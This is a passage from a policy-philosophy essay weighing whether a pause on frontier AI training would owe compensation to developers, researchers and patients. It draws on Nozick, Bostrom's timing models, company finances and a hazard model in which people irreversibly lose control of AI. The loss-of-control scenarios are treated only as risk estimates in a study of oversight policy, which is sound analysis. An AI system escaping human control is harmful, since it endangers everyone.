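The majority's answer has some force against Ben, whose service might never find the right diagnosis, and much more against Anna, because the drugs in the case, unlike hers, already existed. But the court had to decide only whether the Constitution gave patients a right of access, not whether a government that may refuse them access owes them something for it. Nozick's conditional right leaves open the possibility that it does.

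Libertarians can also side with Abigail Burroughs and still support a pause. The FDA's rule largely protects patients from drugs they would choose to take, and Nozick opposes laws that protect adults from themselves. If a dying woman accepts the risk of a toxic drug, he would say that nobody may stop her, so the question of compensating her for the ban doesn't arise. (Defenders of the rule reply that it also protects future patients, because fewer people would join trials if they could buy the drugs.) A pause, by contrast, protects other people from a system that might kill them, and Ben can accept that danger only for himself.

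In 2018 Congress passed the Right to Try Act, which lets some patients with life-threatening illnesses seek, without the FDA's permission, drugs that have completed the first phase of trials. Manufacturers may still refuse to supply the drugs. The Act removed a barrier between willing parties but gave patients no claim on the researcher's work, which is almost exactly the distinction Nozick's example requires.

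### What a delay might cost in lives

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) gives perhaps the boldest estimate of what people could lose by waiting. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for arguing that humanity should give great weight to the risk of its own extinction, deliberately considers only the interests of people alive now in this paper. He points out that about 170,000 people die every day and compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal.

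His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without it, he assumes that the average person has 40 years left. With it, he assumes that medicine could keep everyone's yearly chance of dying as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everybody, launching increases life expectancy when

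(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever x is below about 97 per cent. Nearly all of this comes from the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average person's remaining 40, the same arithmetic would put the limit at about 33 per cent.

A temporary pause corresponds better to his second model, in which waiting makes the launch safer but people go on dying in the meantime. He writes p₀ for the risk if the launch happened today, r for the rate at which safety work reduces that risk, and m₀ and m₁ for people's yearly chance of dying before and after a successful launch. The best time to wait is then

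t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)],

or no time at all if this comes out negative. Suppose the risk is 20 per cent and safety work removes a tenth of it each year. Waiting a year cuts the risk of catastrophe by two percentage points, but one person in 40 dies during that year, and each of them had an 80 per cent chance of reaching the better world. These two effects nearly balance, so the best wait is only about eight months.

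The version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* posted on a discussion forum also gives results for a more cautious model, which assumes that life after a successful launch is twice as good, that people discount the future by 3 per cent a year, and that each extra year of life is worth somewhat less than the one before.

| Yearly fall in the risk | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today |
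|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | launch now | launch now | launch now | never launch |
| 10% | launch now | wait 1.1 years | wait 8.4 years | wait 12.5 years |
| 50% | wait 4.4 months | wait 2.3 years | wait 3.6 years | wait 4.2 years |
| 90% | wait 7.2 months | wait 1.2 years | wait 1.6 years | wait 1.8 years |

Even on these assumptions, a pause of a year or two is often better than none. But if safety work makes no progress, waiting only lets more people die, and in the model an immediate launch is the best choice even at a 50 per cent risk.

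The model seems to exaggerate the harm of a short pause. To give the average person 40 more years of life, Bostrom assumes that one person in 40 dies every year. In a world of eight billion people that would be about 200 million deaths a year, but his own figure of 170,000 a day comes to about 62 million. Most people alive now will die decades from now, when they are old, so a one-year delay would do about a third of the harm the model attributes to it.

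If safety work removes a tenth of the risk each year, an immediate launch is best under his formula whenever the risk is below about 19 per cent. Using the actual death rate lowers this limit to about 6 per cent. The correction matters less for waits of several decades, because the death rate of today's population will have risen by then.

About 31 million people would die during a six-month pause. That is the most deaths the delay could cause, and it would cause that many only if cures would otherwise have arrived the moment the pause began. The pause could also save lives by reducing the risk of catastrophe. If that risk were 20 per cent and fell by a tenth each year, six months would lower it by about one percentage point, saving some 80 million lives on average. If the risk were 5 per cent, the pause would save only about 20 million, fewer than the delay could take. Nobody knows how fast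 safety work reduces the risk, so a government can't use these sums to decide whether to pause.

### Whether AI is bringing cures sooner

AI has clearly begun to help scientists find drugs, but it is much less clear that patients are getting better treatments sooner. Jayatunga and colleagues counted drugs discovered with AI that had reached human trials by the end of 2023. Of the 24 that had completed the first phase, 21 had succeeded, a better rate than is usual for the industry. In the second phase, which tests whether a drug works, four of ten had succeeded, which is about normal.

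One of the more promising results came in 2025 from a trial of rentosertib, a drug that Insilico Medicine developed by using AI to choose both the biological target and the molecule. The trial involved 71 patients in China with idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal scarring of the lungs. After twelve weeks, the amount of air patients could breathe out had risen by an average of about 98 millilitres on the highest dose and fallen by about 20 millilitres on a placebo. Each group had only about 18 patients, so a larger trial could easily produce a different result.

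These drugs came from systems older and mostly more specialised than the frontier models of 2026, so they are poor evidence of what the next generation could do. They do show how the time is spent in developing a drug. Suppose, using invented figures, that AI cuts the search for a drug from four years to two, and trials take another seven. A patient with three years to live gains nothing from the faster search. The patients who lose from a six-month pause are those who would have lived just long enough to get the drug if it had come six months earlier.

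Bostrom doubts that AI systems just short of human-level general intelligence would reduce deaths quickly, because many new treatments need long trials and then take time to reach people around the world. The enormous gains in his models come from superintelligence, and depend on it overcoming these delays. So the larger estimates of lives lost to a pause apply to delaying a system that could transform medicine, and much less to delaying a somewhat better chatbot.

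The loss also depends on what the pause covers. A limit on the largest training runs might not affect specialised systems for drug discovery, which are behind most of the trials so far. Bostrom says that such systems might produce therapies against ageing. In that case, he says, it could make sense to wait much longer for superintelligence, because more people would survive the wait. A government that exempted medical research could therefore reduce both the patients' losses and the pressure to end the pause early.

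Bostrom doesn't oppose every pause. He thinks a pause would be most useful once a highly capable system exists and researchers can study it directly, and his advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He worries more about a government-imposed moratorium, partly because a short one could become permanent. That would be the worst outcome for Anna, and she has good reason to fear it. Bostrom notes that if the people in charge are never very old or very sick, each new group may have its own reasons to keep waiting.

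### Patients who would also be safer

A pause would also make sick people safer, at least if they live long enough to face the danger. Nozick requires the people a ban protects to compensate those it disadvantages, so a patient with a claim to compensation might owe part of it herself.

How much Anna gains from a pause depends on her health. Suppose she has a 40 per cent chance of dying within the next year, and that without a pause AI would have a one-in-twenty chance of preventing that death. A year's pause then lowers her chance of surviving the year by two percentage points. Suppose the pause also lowers the chance of a catastrophe a little over a year from now by one point. Since she has only a 60 per cent chance of being alive to benefit, she gains 0.6 of a point from this and loses overall. A healthy 20-year-old, whose chance of dying in a year is less than one in a thousand, gains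 almost the whole point and loses practically nothing.

For most people with a mild or slow illness, the safety gained from a pause is probably worth more than the treatments they might miss. If the principle gave them a claim, what they owed for their own protection would largely cancel it. People who expect to die soon gain much less protection. A woman with three months to live, for example, gains hardly anything from a ban on training a model that won't be finished for a year.

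Under Nozick's principle, only those who benefit from a ban must pay for it. If the pause doesn't protect the dying woman, the principle may therefore excuse her from helping to compensate a founder whom the pause leaves without a living, even though it gives her no compensation.

A dying patient may care more about her grandchildren's safety than her own treatment. Bostrom points out that grandchildren also love their grandparents, so he expects the two concerns to roughly cancel out. But she can want the pause for her grandchildren's sake only if she thinks the danger is serious, and many dying people will have other hopes or no grandchildren.

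### Counting every death

Someone who judges a policy by its consequences has no reason to care whether the pause forbade Ben to act or only disappointed Anna. If each dies a year early, their deaths are equally bad, and the deaths of a million people like Anna are far worse than anything the pause could do to a company's founders. On this view, asking who has a claim distracts from the greatest harm a pause would do.

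This is a serious rival to Nozick's view, and it exposes a weakness in his check on bad bans, which relies on the cost of compensation to deter them. If Anna has no claim, that cost doesn't include her loss. Her loss can only reduce what she is willing to pay for the pause, and the least she can pay is nothing. If the healthy majority were willing to compensate the developers, it could stop a technology that would have saved her, and Nozick's check would not prevent it.

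A consequentialist may also give extra weight to people who are badly off. Bostrom thinks this would favour an earlier launch, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose from a catastrophe and less time to wait. He answers the objection that people over 70 have already had a full life by citing a study of hospital patients aged 80 or more. Over two-thirds of them would give up at most one month of a remaining year in return for excellent health. People near the end of their lives evidently still want more time, so a consequentialist can't treat their deaths as a small loss.

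Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom's consequentialist case for developing superintelligence leaves out consent, and argues that nobody should take such a step without the agreement of at least a solid majority of the world's population. In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit makes a similar point about Bostrom's surgery analogy. A real patient decides whether to have the operation, and she may care about things that a sum of healthy years leaves out, such as her children's happiness or the survival of the world. Bostrom replied that one can work out the trade-offs for a patient without deciding for her, and that he was analysing one moral view among several, which he doesn't accept as the whole truth.

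His reply is fair as a defence of the paper, since he says the paper doesn't support any particular policy. But the critics are right that the surgery comparison is a poor defence of the developers, because everybody would be on the operating table, including people who feel well and have refused. Nozick would let Anna accept a 97 per cent chance of death for a small chance of a very long life, but not impose that risk on the rest of us, however much she stood to gain.

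Another critic pointed out that the calculation comes out the same whether there is a 97 per cent chance that everybody dies or a certainty that 97 per cent of people do. If launching is worthwhile in the first case, it should apparently be worthwhile to kill 97 per cent of humanity so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Bostrom answered that he never meant to call such a risk acceptable, and that killing people may differ from letting technology advance even when the numbers match. His answer is sensible, but it relies on a distinction between kinds of act that the calculation doesn't contain, and Nozick's theory is about distinctions of that sort.

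Counting consequences also doesn't settle whether a pause does more good than harm. Haggstrom objects that the paper leaves out future generations, and Bostrom acknowledges in a note that his earlier work defended very long delays for their sake if the delays make extinction less likely. Someone who counts only people now alive may want superintelligence within a few years, while someone who counts everyone who might ever live may be willing to wait for centuries, even though far more sick people would die in the meantime.

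Neither of them would conclude that the public owes Anna compensation. If the lost cures outweigh the added safety, the consequentialist calls off the pause. If they don't, he goes ahead with it and gives Anna money only if it would do more good there than elsewhere. He might well spend it on research into motor neurone disease, which could help Anna more than a cheque would.

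## How large the debt could be

Nozick uses the example of taxis to explain how to calculate compensation for disadvantage. People who forbid a man with epilepsy to drive need not pay all his taxi fares, because he would also have spent money on insurance, petrol and repairs if he had run a car. They owe him only the difference between the fares and what he would have spent on the car.

Suppose, with invented figures, that taxis cost $9,000 a year and the car would have cost $6,000. The ban saves him the $6,000, so the public owes him the other $3,000.

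When Nozick turns to the independents, he makes a second deduction, for whatever a person can comfortably afford. If the driver can spare $1,000 a year and still live as other people do, the public owes him $2,000. If he can spare $3,000, it owes him nothing. Together, the two deductions give

debt = cost of a substitute − cost of the forbidden activity − what the person can spare,

with a minimum of zero. Nozick doesn't write this as a formula or mention a minimum. But if a cheap bus pass would meet the driver's needs, the ban saves him money, and nothing in the principle suggests that he should hand the saving to the public.

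The substitute may be basic. Nozick says the agency's payment need only cover an "unfancy policy", so the public would pay for ordinary taxis, not a limousine.

Only money that the ban frees should count as a saving. Suppose $4,000 of the driver's $6,000 is a lease that he can't cancel. The ban then frees only $2,000, and after he contributes the $1,000 he can spare, the public owes him $6,000. Nozick doesn't discuss leases, but he wants the driver to be able to pay for the taxis, and the driver can't spend the lease money on fares. This matters for AI companies, which have contracted for computers years in advance.

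Nozick discusses an independent who protects himself mainly with his own time and energy, so stopping frees no cash to buy a policy. If the policy costs $1,200 a year and he can spare $300, the agency owes him $900, and it can't deduct anything for the hours he used to spend chasing thieves. It also can't leave him to choose between going undefended and taking paid work to cover the premium. This doesn't entitle a researcher whom a pause puts out of work to refuse to look for another job. She was already working for a living, and a new job would replace the old one, whereas the independent would have to earn extra money for something he used to do himself.

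Deducting what a person can spare could penalize saving. Imagine two drivers with the same income, one of whom has saved $20,000 while the other has spent it on holidays. If savings count, the public owes the first driver nothing and may owe the second $3,000. Nozick doesn't say whether savings count. If they do, a company that expected a pause could increase its claim by paying out its cash to shareholders beforehand.

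### What a few hundred people might need

When a ban takes away someone's only livelihood, the public owes them enough to bring them up to an ordinary living. Suppose a researcher can't find a full-time job during a one-year pause, and an ordinary living costs $70,000 a year. Her employer paid for the computers she used, so the ban saves her no money. If she has $20,000 from part-time teaching and savings, the public owes her the other $50,000.

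Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to Mowshowitz (thezvi). Most of them would have no claim. Even if one in twenty, or 265 people, had the researcher's claim, the total would be about $13 million. A founder who had personally guaranteed a start-up's debts might need more than the researcher, and people at other companies might have claims too. Ten times as many claims the size of the researcher's would still total only $133 million.

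### What a laboratory could claim

A company probably has no claim of its own. But even if a court treated a laboratory as a person and counted all the profit it missed during a one-year pause on training as a disadvantage, the deductions would remove nearly all of that amount. This is true even though such a standard is far more generous than Nozick's test.

Anthropic is the best guide to such a laboratory's losses, because it has published its accounts. Its revenue was $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), or about $68 billion a year at that pace. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic kept about 66 cents of each dollar of revenue after paying for the computers that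 serve customers, partners' fees and marketing. At that rate, if newer models would have added $40 billion to the laboratory's sales during the year of the pause, it would lose about $26.4 billion.

The company must first subtract from this sum the training costs it saves. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026) puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at $18.8 billion over nine months. About $8.9 billion of that fell in the first half, which leaves nearly $10 billion for the third quarter, or $40 billion a year. Roughly two-thirds of Anthropic's computing went to training, research and internal use in the first half. If that share held over the year, those uses would cost about $26 billion. A pause that still allowed smaller models and safety research might save half of that, or $13 billion.

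The laboratory would not save all of the $13 billion. Tom's Hardware found that Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft agreed minimums whether or not it uses the computers, and can leave those contracts only in narrow cases, such as a serious breach by the supplier. These contracts are like the driver's lease. But Anthropic also rents computers for short periods at a much higher price, and CNN Chile reports that it spent about $5 billion on these rentals in the third quarter. Assume that the laboratory can let $5 billion of short-term rental lapse during the year and must keep paying for the other $8 billion of capacity.

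The laboratory can use that remaining capacity to serve customers. Anthropic told investors that customers had consistently wanted more than its computers could supply, so the machines probably wouldn't sit unused. In the second quarter, Anthropic made $2.08 in sales for every dollar it spent on computing. At about $2 per dollar, the $8 billion of capacity would bring in $16 billion of sales, and the laboratory would keep about $13 billion after partners' fees and marketing.

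The third deduction is for reduced competition. Anthropic says that its Opus 5.5 model cut the cost of a task by about 40 per cent compared with Opus 5, partly through a lower price. If no rival can release a better model for a year, the laboratory has less reason to cut prices and can spend less on keeping its customers. Nobody has estimated what this would be worth, so take $5 billion. The remaining loss is

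$26.4 billion − $5 billion − $13 billion − $5 billion = $3.4 billion.

The laboratory can count either the rent it would save by giving up a computer or the sales it could make by using it, but not both. Anthropic pays SpaceXAI about $3.1 billion a month under a contract that either side can end on 90 days' notice once its initial periods end in early 2027. If a one-year pause began in April 2027 and Anthropic gave notice the same day, it could save nine months' rent, or about $28 billion, but it would lose the use of those computers for those months.

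Finally, the laboratory must deduct from its claim whatever it can spare. Anthropic held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and had $69.8 billion in purchase and lease payments due within twelve months. It can absorb a loss of $3.4 billion, or even the full $26.4 billion, so the public owes it nothing.

A ban on models already in use would be much harsher, since the laboratory would lose all its revenue. Anthropic's costs other than computing were running at about $31 billion a year. If it paid those and the $69.8 billion out of its reserves, it would have about $31 billion left after a year, so it could survive one such year but probably not two.

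OpenAI has less room. It had revenue of about $10 billion in the third quarter and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*. Unless investors keep supplying money, it would have to cut its spending by about half. A pause might scare investors away, but it would also reduce how much money OpenAI needs by stopping some of the spending that causes the loss.

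### What a year's delay costs the owners

Full compensation would cover everything the laboratory's owners lose. In the simplest case, the company still pays them every dollar it would have paid without the pause, but a year later.

Money that arrives later is worth less, because its owner could have invested it in the meantime. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, $110 next year is worth $100 today. If the company is worth V, the discount rate is r and the pause lasts T years, the owners lose

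V × [1 − 1/(1 + r)^T].

For one year at 10 per cent this is 1 − 1/1.1, or about 9.1 per cent of the company's value.

At its offer price of $83 a share, Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion, counting shares that employees and others have yet to receive. OpenAI's finance chief confirmed a valuation of $1.25 trillion in November 2026, according to Journal du Net's *OpenAI lève 11 milliards de dollars pour une valorisation de 1 250 milliards* (2026). For a laboratory worth $1.4 trillion, which is between the two, a one-year delay would cost the owners about $127 billion, almost 10,000 times the $13 million for the researchers.

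The right discount rate is uncertain. Mowshowitz puts the return on Anthropic's junior debt at about 8.5 per cent. Shareholders get paid after lenders if the company fails, so they should want a higher return. The table shows the loss to the owners of the $1.4 trillion laboratory, in billions of dollars.

| Length of pause | 8.5% discount rate | 10% discount rate | 15% discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|
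| 3 months | 28 | 33 | 48 |
| 6 months | 56 | 65 | 94 |
| 1 year | 110 | 127 | 183 |
| 2 years | 211 | 243 | 341 |

Amodei's proposed wait of up to 90 days would fall in the top row if it delayed everything the company does. It would probably delay much less, because the company could keep selling the new model in the meantime.

The company could still sell its existing models during a longer pause, but those sales account for little of its value so far, so the simple case probably doesn't exaggerate the loss by much. CNN Chile gives Anthropic's adjusted operating profit as $4.1 billion for nine months, a tiny fraction of its $1.5 trillion value. Investors are paying mainly for what the company may earn from models it hasn't built yet, and a pause would delay those earnings.

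The simple case may also understate the loss. It assumes that the company's bills are delayed by a year too, but most of its suppliers won't wait. Anthropic has about $447.5 billion in purchases and leases due before the end of 2030. If it had to pay for them on time while all its revenue came a year later, its owners could lose up to $41 billion more, though the company would have the use of the computers.

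The simple case also assumes that the company's position is unchanged when training resumes. That is reasonable if all its rivals stop, but not if foreign developers carry on. Suppose they permanently take a tenth of its future earnings. The owners then get nine-tenths of what they expected, a year late, and lose about 18 per cent of the company's value, or $255 billion. A pause in one country could therefore cost the owners twice as much as a worldwide one.

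Another difficulty is that full compensation depends on the share price. Anthropic sold its shares at $83, and trading opened the next day at $111.50, which put the company's value above $2 trillion. Full compensation for a one-year pause would have risen overnight from about $136 billion to about $182 billion, although neither the pause nor the owners' needs would have changed. Compensation for disadvantage doesn't change in this way, because an owner's rent is the same on both days.

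### The most that safety could cost

Market compensation is the price the laboratory could have obtained by negotiation. The lowest price it would accept is its own loss, about $127 billion for a one-year pause. The highest price the people protected by the pause would pay is what the added safety is worth to them.

Governments already put a money value on small changes in the risk of death when they decide whether a safer road is worth building. The usual measure, the value of a statistical life, is based on what people give up to be safer. If 100,000 people would each pay $130 to cut their chance of dying by one in 100,000, together they would pay $13 million and, on average, one fewer of them would die. The US Department of Transportation's figure is about $13 million in 2023 prices. It adds up what many people would pay for small reductions in risk, so it measures the value of safety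 rather than the price of a particular person's life.

The next table applies the $13 million to 340 million Americans. The last column compares the total with the owners' loss of $127 billion.

| Fall in each person's risk of death | Worth to each person | Worth to all Americans | More than the owners' loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $13 | $4.4 billion | no |
| 1 in 100,000 | $130 | $44 billion | no |
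| 1 in 10,000 | $1,300 | $442 billion | yes |
| 1 in 1,000 | $13,000 | $4.4 trillion | yes |
| 1 in 100 | $130,000 | $44 trillion | yes |

In the last row, the ceiling is nearly 350 times the laboratory's loss, and the two sides could settle on any price between those amounts. The larger figures are too high to take literally. The $13 million comes from choices about small risks, and the total in the last row is more than the US economy produces in a year. Most people also don't have $130,000 to give up, and the ceiling can't exceed what they have.

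With several companies, there might be no market price. Suppose three companies are training equally dangerous models and any one of them could cause the catastrophe. Buying out two of them would achieve little while the third carried on, so almost all the benefit would come with the last agreement, and each company would want to be the last to sell. They would also have no reason to compete on price, because the public has to restrain all of them. This strengthens Nozick's argument against paying the market price.

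### When the protected gain less than the forbidden lose

Nozick judges a ban by whether the people it protects would pay the compensation it requires, and the value of a statistical life already measures what people would pay for safety.

If the public pays only for disadvantages, the test is easy to pass. The $13 million for the 265 researchers is about the value of one life, so the pause passes if, on average, it saves at least two Americans. It would pass even if it cut each person's risk by only one in a hundred million.

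A stricter version of the test would count everything the owners lose. The $127 billion is worth about 9,800 lives, so the pause passes if it cuts each American's risk of death by more than about one in 35,000. If Anthropic and OpenAI are both delayed by a year, the loss is about $250 billion, and the pause must save about 19,000 lives, or one American in 18,000.

Nozick's version is the weaker of the two because it compares the gain with the disadvantages, and this is a serious fault. A pause that saved three lives and cost shareholders $127 billion would pass, although hardly anyone would choose it if they had to bear the whole cost themselves. Nozick could reply that the shareholders have no right to gains that depend on exposing other people to danger, but that shows only that the public may keep the money. A government should still consider whether so little safety is worth destroying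 so much wealth, as the stricter version requires.

A ban would also protect people outside the United States. If the other 7.7 billion people valued their safety at only a tenth of the American figure, they would add more than twice as much to the benefit as Americans do. The lower figure reflects what they can afford, not how much they want to live. Because Nozick's check relies on willingness to pay, it gives less weight to the safety of the poor, and a ban that protected mainly poor people could fail the test even if it saved many more lives.

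### Whether a pause removes any risk

All of this assumes that a pause makes people safer. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, shows that it may not. Gan's model includes two kinds of danger. The danger from having a capable system in the world builds up with every month the system is in use. The danger from training a stronger system that nobody yet understands depends on how far the company advances, not how fast.

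Existing systems keep running during a pause, and when it ends, the company takes the same steps it would have taken without it. If nobody learns anything in the meantime, the pause adds months of exposure to the existing systems and makes the later steps no safer. It lowers the total risk only if researchers use the time to learn how to make AI safer, and if what they learn works on the stronger models that come afterwards.

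Gan's numerical scenario begins with an AI that can fully automate software engineering and ends with one that surpasses top experts at virtually all mental work. At full speed, the transition takes 18 months and carries a 75 per cent chance that people irreversibly lose control of AI. Both figures come from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Surveys of AI researchers report a far lower risk, 5 to 10 per cent.

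In the scenario, a twelve-month pause at the start cuts the 75 per cent to 40 per cent. Gan works with cumulative hazard, H, which adds up the danger month by month and gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H). A probability of 75 per cent corresponds to a hazard of 1.386. Each month of safety research removes 8.3 per cent of all later hazard, so after twelve months about 36 per cent is left:

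1.386 × 0.356 = 0.493.

The existing system adds 0.018 while everyone waits. The total is 0.511, which corresponds to a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe.

Gan chose the 8.3 per cent because it produces the 40 per cent, so the result is not evidence that a pause would work so well. The 40 per cent was the AI Futures Project's guess about a different policy, a government limit on each company's risk that outside assessors would enforce. Nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes. The model is more useful for showing how much the result depends on that number. If safety research were twice as productive, the calculation would give a risk of about 17 per cent, and if it were half as productive, about 57 per cent. If the research achieved nothing, the risk would rise to slightly above 75 per cent, and the public would still have paid for the pause.

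In this scenario, an early pause would reduce the total risk even if research were only about 2 per cent as productive as Gan assumes, because the first system isn't very dangerous and using it during the pause adds little risk. But by the end of the 18 months, using the current system for another month would carry a risk of more than 40 per cent. A government that paused then would have to stop people from using the system as well as stop further training. Gan allows that later research may be more productive, which would favour the late pause that Bostrom prefers. For that to work, however, the system would have to be capable enough for researchers to learn from it and not yet too dangerous to keep running.

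The risk also depends on how the laboratory uses its computers during the pause. In Gan's scenario, if they all serve customers, researchers learn at half the usual speed, and the same calculation gives a 57 per cent risk. If the computers that had been doing capability research switch to safety research, researchers learn about twice as fast as usual, and the risk falls to about 15 per cent. Using idle computers to serve customers reduced the stylised laboratory's loss by $13 billion. A government that wanted a safer pause would have to forbid some of this use, which would add to the owners' loss. Even the whole $13 billion would be a small price for such a reduction in risk.

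Because a rival country might catch up in about a year if the leader stopped, Gan also limits the delay to each advance to twelve months. The government in the model wants to keep the monthly hazard below roughly 5 per cent as well. To do that, safety research has to make the final system about 57 times less dangerous, which takes at least 17 months even if every computer works on it. If the research were less than about 57 per cent as productive as assumed, no rule could meet both limits. At half the assumed productivity, for example, the research would take at least 34 months, and the whole period would end at least 16 months late.

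A pause still looks worthwhile in the model when the starting risk is lower. With a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed, a year's pause reduces the risk to about 2 per cent if safety research is as productive as Gan assumes. That fall of three percentage points is about a thousand times what the stricter test requires. But the research might also be a thousand times less productive, and then the pause would only add risk. The decision depends much more on whether the research works than on how much the owners lose.

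### If patients have a claim

Patients' claims need a separate calculation because they are weaker than the developers' and could be far larger. Nozick's formula applies directly to Ben, who would lose his diagnostic service. Suppose a clinic that would do the same job charges $5,000 a year, Ben's subscription cost $1,200, and he can spare another $800. The public would owe him the remaining $3,000. If 500,000 people were in his position, the total would be $1.5 billion. It would be zero if the pause covered only training, because they would keep the service.

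The formula doesn't work for Anna, because no substitute exists for a treatment that nobody has invented. If her claim counted at all, the natural way to price it would be the value of a statistical life. In the earlier example, she lost two percentage points of survival, which would be worth $260,000, and gained 0.6 of a point, which would be worth $78,000, so her net loss would be $182,000. Paying her that amount would be full compensation, but of an odd kind, since the chance she lost may never have existed.

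About three million Americans die every year. If a one-year pause delayed treatments that would have saved one in a thousand of them, 3,000 more people would die, a loss valued at $39 billion. If the treatments would have saved one in a hundred, the figure would be $390 billion, three times the loss to the laboratory's owners. Because drug trials are slow, the smaller figure, or one below it, is more likely.

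A fair affordability test should also count these deaths, whether or not the patients receive any money. Counting 3,000 deaths raises the cost of the pause from $127 billion to $166 billion. To pass the test, the pause must then cut each American's risk by about one in 27,000 instead of one in 35,000. Even if the owners' loss were ignored, the pause would have to prevent more than 3,000 deaths from AI to save more lives than it took.

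## Who would pay, and in what form

In Nozick's account, the clients of the protective agency owe the compensation, rather than society as a whole, because they are the people "promulgating and benefiting from the prohibition". A person owes something only if he helps impose the ban and it makes him safer, so holders of the agency's second policy, which places no restrictions on the independents, owe nothing.

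A government would normally fund compensation for a pause from taxes, including taxes paid by people who voted against the pause or think frontier AI is harmless.

### Taxpayers who oppose the pause

Carla, a hypothetical taxpayer, thinks the chance that AI will kill anyone is negligible. She voted against the pause and wouldn't pay anything for it.

Carla, who voted against the pause and thinks the risk isn't real, owes nothing under Nozick's principle. If she is right, the pause doesn't protect her. If she is wrong, it makes her safer, but she still had no part in imposing it. A client of Nozick's protective agency authorises its ban by buying a policy, but it is hard to see how voting against a law could authorise it. A government that taxes Carla to support a founder ruined by the pause therefore makes her pay a debt that other people owe.

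Nozick's agency can respect a client's refusal because it can leave him unprotected. If he declines the policy, an independent who judges guilt by reading tea leaves may punish him. Nobody can sell a pause this way, because a model that escaped control would be as dangerous to people who had paid as to people who hadn't. Suppose only people who ticked a box on their tax form to say they wanted the pause had to pay for it. Carla would leave the box blank because she doesn't want the pause, but many frightened people who did want it would also leave it blank so they could spend the money on other things.

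Nozick recognizes this problem. He points out that when an agreement needs nearly everybody, it will usually work whether or not any one person joins, so each person does better by staying out. He offers no remedy, and he doesn't think this entitles the others to force anyone to join.

How much this matters depends on the measure of compensation. If the public owed $133 million, the higher of the earlier totals for researchers, that would be about 39 cents per American, or $39 each if only one in a hundred contributed. A charity could probably raise that. To cover one large laboratory's full loss of $127 billion, the same contributors would have to pay about $37,000 each. A voluntary fund is realistic only under Nozick's smallest measure. If the supporters of a pause wouldn't raise even that much, Nozick would have to say they had no right to impose it.

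Real governments don't work on these terms. They tax pacifists to pay for the army, and someone who accepts this will see nothing unusual in taxing Carla for a pause. One can use Nozick's answer about what the developers should receive and still raise the money through ordinary taxes, but justifying the tax then requires a different theory.

Some AI companies might owe more than Carla. Amodei has asked for binding limits on every frontier developer, which would also make his staff safer. Nozick's clients do something similar when they buy the policy that forbids private punishment. If such a law left the founder of a small rival unable to earn a living, it would seem fairer to charge Anthropic than a taxpayer who had opposed the law. Nozick doesn't say whether campaigning for a ban counts as imposing it.

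### The neighbourhood broadcasts

Another argument is that Carla should pay because she benefits. Under Hart's principle of fairness, people who restrict their liberty in a just scheme have a right to similar restraint from others who benefit from it. If they may also enforce that right, they don't need Carla's consent.

Nozick answers this argument with his story of the neighbours' public address system. He thinks you may refuse to take your turn running it even if you have sometimes opened your window to listen, because you may have known all along that a year of the broadcasts wasn't worth a day of your time.

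Nozick also rejects a version of the principle that applies only to people who gain more from the scheme than they give up by doing their share. If you gain only slightly from the broadcasts while your neighbours treasure them, he doubts that you owe as much work as they do. You might also prefer that they read the Talmud instead of philosophy, in which case taking part would make the present scheme harder to change. He also says that nobody may throw a book into your house and then take money from you for it, even if you have nothing better to spend it on. He concludes that no version of the principle would remove the need for people's consent.

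This is convincing about entertainment, but a pause differs in two ways. Nobody can avoid its effects, and hardly anyone would rather face the danger than pay a small share. A man who is terrified of AI might gladly pay $39 to be safer but keep quiet because he expects others to pay. He does seem to treat them unfairly, and charging him $39 doesn't force him to buy something he wouldn't want at that price. Carla has a much better complaint, since she sincerely thinks she is getting nothing. Fairness may therefore justify charging the frightened man and not Carla, but a tax collector can't tell them apart.

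Hart's principle also primarily requires restraint rather than money. Carla doesn't train frontier models, so she has nothing to stop doing, whereas a foreign country with its own AI laboratory could stop training them.

### Countries that gain without forbidding anything

Suppose that only the United States and China pause AI development. They have about 1.7 billion of the world's 8 billion people. The other 6.3 billion also become safer, although their governments have forbidden nothing. On Nozick's view, those 6.3 billion people owe nothing, like the neighbour who enjoyed the broadcasts, so the two countries that paused owe all the compensation.

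Compensation would cost little if it were owed only to researchers and founders who can't earn a living, but full compensation would cost more. The owners of Anthropic and OpenAI would lose about $250 billion from a year's delay. That is roughly $735 each if split among Americans, or about $31 each if split among everyone in the world.

This also distorts Nozick's check on bad bans, which relies on the people who want a ban being willing to pay for it. Suppose a pause requires $100 billion in compensation, and the added safety is worth $60 billion to Americans and $90 billion to everyone else. The total benefit would exceed the compensation by $50 billion, but Americans would lose $40 billion if they paid for the pause alone, so they wouldn't impose it. Foreign governments could solve the problem by contributing $50 billion, but each would prefer that another government pay, for the reason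 Nozick gives about joint agreements.

A country that stayed out of the pause might even be entitled to money for its residents. If a French laboratory went on training dangerous models, the Americans and Chinese could claim a right to forbid that too, and they would then owe compensation to any French researcher whom the ban left without a living. Under Hart's principle, France would instead have to stop its own laboratory, because it benefits from the others' restraint. That seems the better result. Nozick's broadcasting example does little to discredit it, because France would be adding to the danger as well as enjoying the safety.

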